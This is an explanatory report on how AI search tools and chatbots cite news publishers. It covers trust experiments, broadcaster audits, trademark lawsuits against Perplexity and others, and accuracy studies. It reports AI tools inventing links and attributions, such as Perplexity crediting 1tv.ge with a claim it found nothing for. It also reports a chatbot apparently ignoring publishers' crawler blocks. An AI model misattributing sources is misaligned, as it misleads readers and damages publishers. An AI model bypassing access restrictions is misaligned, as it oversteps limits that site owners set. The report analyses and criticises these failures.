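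Another weakness is that the broadcasters judged answers about their own journalism. They want clearer attribution and more control over their content, and they have asked regulators to consider how prominently AI tools feature public broadcasters. This gives them a motive to mark harshly. That motive hardly matters for the fires answer, since anyone can see that none of the five links goes to CBC, but it matters more for judgments such as whether a problem is "significant" or whether Wikipedia is a suitable source. Independent graders could settle much of this by re-marking a sample.

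### Do wrong citations still raise trust?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccines. They randomized whether the answers included reference links, and whether those links were valid or were invented or broken. References made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. Whether the references were valid made no significant difference, even though participants could have clicked the links to check.

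References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine subjects: inflation policy, civilian oversight of police, and jobs that AI might replace. On average, participants trusted an AI answer less than the same information presented as ordinary search results, although this difference did not hold up in one of the robustness checks. References may therefore make up for only part of people's lower trust in AI answers.

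In a second experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a website that used ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. Some participants unknowingly received random citations taken from other people's questions. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that random ones reduced this gain by 0.27 points, or about two-thirds.

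That is weak evidence that people can tell good citations from bad ones. Each citation appeared as a numeral, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. For those answers to account for the whole loss, their ratings would have had to drop by almost three points. But the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

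Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the loss. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every effect, including the gain from citations, look more certain than it is.

Votes by people using AI search for their own purposes are consistent with Li and Aral's experiment. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed a website where people compare two anonymous AI search answers and choose the better one. In about 800 conversations, users' preference for an answer was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations as with supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 (zero would mean no association). This is only a correlation, and a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim.

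Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots with questions from BBC reporting and found that those that cited pages more often were not consistently more accurate. This weakens the case for trusting an answer because it has citations.

### Does the name of the publisher matter?

These studies tested citations in general, while the publishers' argument is about the names of news brands. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), which represents UK publishers, commissioned an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports that trust in an AI answer was over 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

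Respected brands may raise trust in AI answers, as Reeves concludes, but the survey can't establish it. People who trust most things will tend to trust both the source and the answer, and asking about the source draws attention to a name respondents might otherwise have overlooked. The AOP also has an interest in the result, since its members want AI companies to pay for their work.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 1,534 comparisons from the Search Arena data in which both answers cited news. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets was significantly associated with which answer people preferred.

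This suggests that readers don't weigh the brand carefully, but it isn't decisive. At least about nine in ten news citations went to outlets rated as high quality, so users had few poor sources to reject. They also voted for the answer they preferred, which may not have been the one they trusted.

People may care about news brands when surveyed but barely notice them in an ordinary AI answer. If so, most of the unearned trust comes from the presence of a link, regardless of the publisher. That would weaken the publishers' claim that AI companies are trading on their particular reputations, but readers would still be misled.

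### Who checks, and who gets the blame

In the same Ipsos survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, according to *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026). For a Google search with an AI Overview, the figure was 34%.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives an even lower figure. Across 27 countries and territories, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% for search engines. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, about 44% said they regularly click through. They were also more likely than search engine users to say they click to verify the news.

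These figures are all self-reported, and people tend to overstate good habits. Ding and colleagues recorded behavior instead. In their experiment, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, but participants left nine in ten of the answers unchecked. Checking meant only hovering over a numeral, not reading the page. Readers therefore seem to open few of the links, but these results don't show that most readers never open any.

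Citing a trusted source doesn't always discourage readers from checking an answer. In the Ipsos survey, 32% of people who completely trusted the source said they would stop at the answer, but almost half of those who trusted it at least somewhat said they would click a link. Li and Aral also found that people clicked more when answers had references.

The EBU cites BBC research on blame, in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. The question was hypothetical, so the result is weak evidence of how much trust publishers have actually lost. It also concerns readers who learn of the error, whereas the worry about unearned trust concerns readers who don't. A publisher can face both problems at once, but usually with different readers.

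Some of the broadcasters' examples show how publishers could be blamed for AI errors. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison, was exonerated. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still underway. The BBC journalist who assessed the answer called it unfair to the police and wrote that it "would lead to an editorial complaint". The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found invented links to its own site and worried that readers would think it had quietly removed stories on polarizing topics.

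### Accurate links that still mislead

Readers who opened the link would have seen that Gemini had falsely credited CBC. Opening the link helps less when the page does contain the claim but doesn't reliably show where it came from or whether it is still true.

Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a real BBC article, but the article was from 2006. Perplexity based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire. That part included the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions.

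In other cases, the trail is too long for most readers to follow. Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk's appeal to extremists to a Wikipedia page, which attributes it to "some media outlets" and cites an article in Le Monde. Gemini did not link to the Wikipedia page, so a reader who wanted to know who first made the claim would have had to find the page and then pay to read the article.

Readers may also not know what kind of site a link leads to. ChatGPT and Copilot both used prvnizpravy.cz, whose name means "first news" in Czech, as a source to explain why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits. The Czech broadcaster ČRo noted that the Czech army's secret service had designated the site as spreading Russian disinformation. A site that poses as a local newspaper could also benefit from readers' unfamiliarity with it, because its name and layout would reassure those who clicked the link.

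### False attribution as a trademark claim

Copyright does little to help a publisher when an AI search tool invents a passage and credits it to one of the publisher's newspapers, because the tool hasn't copied anything. Publishers have therefore added claims under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. One is false designation of origin, which means using a name in a way likely to confuse people about who produced or approved something. Another is dilution, which means weakening or tarnishing a famous name, whether or not anyone is confused.

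Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the publisher of the New York Post made both claims in a suit against Perplexity. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025), these claims concern "made-up text (hallucinations)" that Perplexity credited to the publishers. The publishers also allege that Perplexity infringed copyright by copying their articles into its index and reproducing them in answers. The New York Times filed a suit with similar claims on December 5, 2025, according to AI CERTs.

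Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that Perplexity responded to the Times by arguing that merely citing a source does not suggest to consumers that Perplexity and the source are affiliated. The argument seems right for an ordinary citation, since nobody thinks the Times approved every essay that cites it. It is less convincing when the tool presents invented text as the newspaper's own reporting. It also doesn't fully answer the dilution claim, which does not depend on confusion.

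Perplexity has other defenses. In February 2026 it accused Dow Jones and the Post of repeatedly prompting its chatbot to reproduce paywalled articles to manufacture evidence, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity accuses Dow Jones of manipulating AI results in lawsuit* (2026). The accusation concerns the copyright claims more than the invented text. In a separate suit by CNN, Perplexity argued in August that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports.

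Rulings against other AI companies suggest that judges take the trademark theory seriously. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon in New York refused to dismiss trademark claims against the AI company Cohere over invented articles displayed with publishers' trademarks, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* calls this the most novel part of the case. A month later, another judge of the same court allowed dilution claims over AI output to proceed against OpenAI, according to Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. At this stage judges decide only whether the alleged conduct could be unlawful. The publishers still have to prove their allegations, and neither ruling binds the judges in the Perplexity cases.

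The Dow Jones suit is in the same court. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss it or move it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). Her decision addressed jurisdiction and venue, not whether false attribution violates trademark law.

In spring 2026 the two sides were still fighting over evidence. The court denied the publishers documents on how Perplexity measures its product's performance, but in April it ordered the company to hand over seven more months of user-activity logs (Moreno, 2026, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*). Depending on what they record, the logs could show how often Perplexity gave ordinary users, rather than publishers gathering evidence, invented text under the Journal's name.

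## The AI companies' case, and how well citations hold up in 2026

Outside court, AI companies seldom respond to individual examples of misattribution, but they do defend their products publicly in general terms. They say that links let readers check an answer and find the publisher, that publishers can control whether their pages appear, that the companies are working with partners on citation accuracy, and that the products are improving fast.

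### What the companies say for themselves

Critics tend to underrate the argument that links let readers check a chatbot's answers. A chatbot that answers from its training data alone gives readers no source to check. If it wrongly cites a Time article as the source of a reader's letter, they can at least open the article and see that the letter isn't there. WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, reports in *OpenAI's 2026* (2026) that in January 2026 Varun Shetty of OpenAI called proper citation and as many links out as possible "core non-negotiables".

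Google has tried to make citations easier to check. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, would put more links beside the text they relate to. On desktop, hovering over a link would show the name of the site or the title of the page. Such a preview would have exposed the error in Gemini's "CBC News" sentence about the Los Angeles fires, because the link beside it went to NPR. It would not show when an article from the right outlet lacks the claim. Readers also have to look at the links, and Reeves reports that only about one in four ChatGPT users say they click on them.

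How much control publishers have depends on the company. OpenAI says on its help page *Publishers and Developers* that sites should allow its search crawler if they want ChatGPT to summarize their content. If a site blocks the crawler, OpenAI may still show a page's title and link in its web browser, Atlas. Microsoft says it respects robots.txt, but Columbia Journalism Review points out that Copilot uses the same crawler as the Bing search engine, so a publisher that wants to block Copilot has to leave Bing too.

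In June 2026 Google began testing a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode without affecting its ranking in ordinary results. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presents this as a response to feedback from publishers and talks with regulators. The UK's competition regulator had already imposed a binding requirement, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Only some site owners have the setting so far, and sites are included by default (PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*). The claim that publishers are in control was therefore only starting to become true in mid-2026, for a product with 2.5 billion monthly users.

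OpenAI told the Tow Center in 2025 that it had "collaborated with partners to improve in-line citation accuracy", but gave no figures. When it announced a deal with the Brazilian publishers Folha and UOL in May 2026, it again stressed attribution and links to original sources. Outsiders can't tell from these stated aims how often the links are right. The EBU has asked AI companies to publish their results regularly by language and market, which would answer much of that question.

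The remaining claim, about pace, is the easiest to test. Time's Mark Howard said the products would never again be as bad as they were in early 2025, citing the size of the companies' engineering teams and investments. He also said "shame on them" of any consumer who expected the free products to be 100% accurate. Time was a partner of two of the companies, but their tools had sometimes got its articles wrong.

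### Have the tools improved?

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024, and again in mid-2025 as one of the 22 broadcasters in the EBU's study. The EBU compares the BBC's results from the two rounds, using 362 answers from the first and 237 from the second. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about eight points. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

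Sourcing improved for three of the four tools. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems dropped from 27% to 10%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity also ended between 10% and 15%. Gemini stayed at about 47%, even though it had largely stopped leaving links out. Across all four tools, the number of answers with no link to a specific page fell from 25 in the first round, mostly Gemini's, to one in the second.

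The two rounds are not fully comparable, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first and free versions in the second, and some definitions changed. If paid versions are better, the figures understate the improvement, but the Tow Center's results are a reason not to assume that paid versions are better.

A more recent test is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a Stanford-led study by Suzgun and colleagues. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected each day's top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used a language model to turn the stories into 150 five-option multiple-choice questions a day about specific details, such as a figure or a place. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search on.

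Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct. Suzgun and colleagues note that on RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from English-language news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but accuracy has clearly risen.

Multiple choice inflates a chatbot's score because the chatbot can rule out options or recognize the right one. On April 6 the researchers asked the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 87% to 70% or 71%, depending on which language model marked the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell the least, by 11 points, and GPT-4o mini's fell the most, by 22. People who type in a question don't supply five possible answers, so the lower scores are closer to everyday use. People also misremember things, and when the researchers added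 a subtle false detail to their questions, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions got only 19% to 70% right.

Today's tools would probably score higher, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. Even in April, two of the three models that graded the answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were newer than any of the six tested.

So Howard seems to have been right about the answers. There is less evidence on citations, because Suzgun and colleagues gave a chatbot full marks for a correct answer whatever page it cited. In a 2026 test of leading chatbots, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable but the chatbots as inconsistent in how openly they attributed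 claims to sources.

### Does a citation mean the answer is sound?

Suzgun and colleagues told all six chatbots to cite their sources and compared how often each one cited them with how often it was right.

| Chatbot | Correct (multiple choice) | Answers with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
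| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about half the time (p = 0.54). But with only six chatbots, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a real link. The test also compares chatbots with each other, whereas a reader usually wants to know whether one chatbot's answers are more reliable when they come with a source.

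Checking each claim in an answer against the cited pages is more informative. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this for a product that Google says generally doesn't hallucinate in the way other language models might. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches on Google, about half of them on sport, and got 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into single claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages its overview cited, typically eight.

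Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% were not consistently supported: 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were points on which the cited pages contradicted each other. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, and the two errors both favoured Google.

A bigger doubt is that the researchers didn't read YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14% of the citations and may have been the source of some of the missing claims. If those sites supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because it also counts as supported about 1,400 claims that another cited page contradicts. If only the claims missing from the readable pages are counted as supported, the rate is about 6.7%. Some weather claims also failed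 only because the forecast pages had changed before the researchers fetched them.

The error rate per claim was low, but the overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and only 42% of them had every claim supported. For political searches, 93.7% of claims were supported, somewhat more than average.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result for the same product. In September 2026 the researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google and used a program called HallOumi to check statements in the overviews against the pages cited for them. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. It had been stricter than human coders on a sample, so the researchers corrected the figure to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

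Subject matter can't explain the gap between the two studies, because health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' results, with 94.8% of claims supported (though they had only 74 health overviews). Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder, and the questions were long, averaging 44 words. But the support rate measured by HallOumi fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either.

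More of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as support. Suppose an overview says that repairs to Marlow's bridge will cost $4 million and cites the Marlow Courier for it, but the figure is in a council document cited two lines later. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported because they searched all the cited pages together, while Agnoli and colleagues would not, because the Courier page doesn't contain the figure. Agnoli and colleagues also checked longer passages, about seven per overview, and a long passage can fail because of one detail.

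The looser measure is the right one for a reader who wants to know whether Google invented the $4 million. The stricter one is closer to the publishers' complaint, because the Courier is getting credit for a figure it never printed. Neither study focused on news or gives an error rate for news citations.

Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose statements had better support were no more accurate, and the 320 overviews with no sources scored about as well as the rest. Perhaps the model writes an answer from its training and the system then finds pages that roughly match, in which case the links would be a poor guide to where the answer came from. The researchers couldn't distinguish this from other explanations, such as outdated cited pages.

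### Who is responsible for the missing credit?

Every question in Suzgun and colleagues' study came from a BBC story. Yet GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never did. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%.

Grok was the only one of these four that appeared to treat the BBC fairly, but Suzgun and colleagues suggest that it may have cited the BBC more often because xAI was less careful about the broadcaster's restrictions. The BBC uses robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that take its content without permission, so a company that complies will rarely cite it. The researchers mention a report by DataDome, a bot-detection company, in which one request for Grok to open a page produced 16 visits from 12 IP addresses, none identified as xAI's. If that is the reason, ranking chatbots by how often they credit the BBC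 would put the one that ignored its wishes first.

When an AI search tool obeys a publisher's block, each of its options has a drawback. Suppose the Marlow Courier blocks a tool and a reader asks why the bridge is shut. The tool can decline to answer, which doesn't help the reader and does little for the Courier. It can answer from the blogger's summary and cite the blogger, which accurately shows what the tool read but credits someone who did none of the reporting. It could also add a link to the Courier's article without opening it. This would look like proper credit, but the tool couldn't check whether the article supported the sentence, so it would risk the kind of citation that publishers complain about.

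Journalists get round this by writing that a blog, citing the Courier, says the bolts had cracked. A tool could do the same without visiting the blocked page if the blogger named the Courier. Otherwise, it might be unable to identify where the story started. Showing only the title and link of a blocked article, as OpenAI may do in Atlas, is another partial solution, because it points readers to the reporting without implying that the tool used it.

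Publishers can consistently ask for both control and credit. The EBU asks for clear attribution where a publisher has authorized the use of its content. Credit is harder to settle when a publisher has withheld a story but its facts are widely available online. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions correctly while almost never citing the BBC, so other pages evidently had most of the facts. A publisher that blocks a tool can keep its article out of the answer but not the news the article reports, so it should expect to lose some credit.

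Blocking may also reduce accuracy. In about a third of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, the chatbot had found a different page on the same subject with different details. One question was what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%.

But blocking can't fully explain errors like this one. Grok cited the BBC roughly eight or nine times a day in each of the other five languages but only about twice a day in Hindi, and all six chatbots did worst in Hindi. If Grok could reach the BBC's other services, its trouble with Hindi more likely came from failing to find the right page than from being blocked.

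Blocking also doesn't explain one of the failures in the Tow Center's 2025 test. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, but Copilot declined more questions than any other tool.

Invented links are the clearest case, because a tool that is blocked from reading a page can leave the link out instead of making up an address. The broadcaster NRK got invented links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. Blocking is an even weaker excuse for Grok 3's 154 links to error pages, because xAI had not made its crawler's name public, so publishers could hardly have singled it out in robots.txt.

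A block also doesn't explain why some tools attribute a claim to a site after finding nothing there. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing on GPB's site, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".
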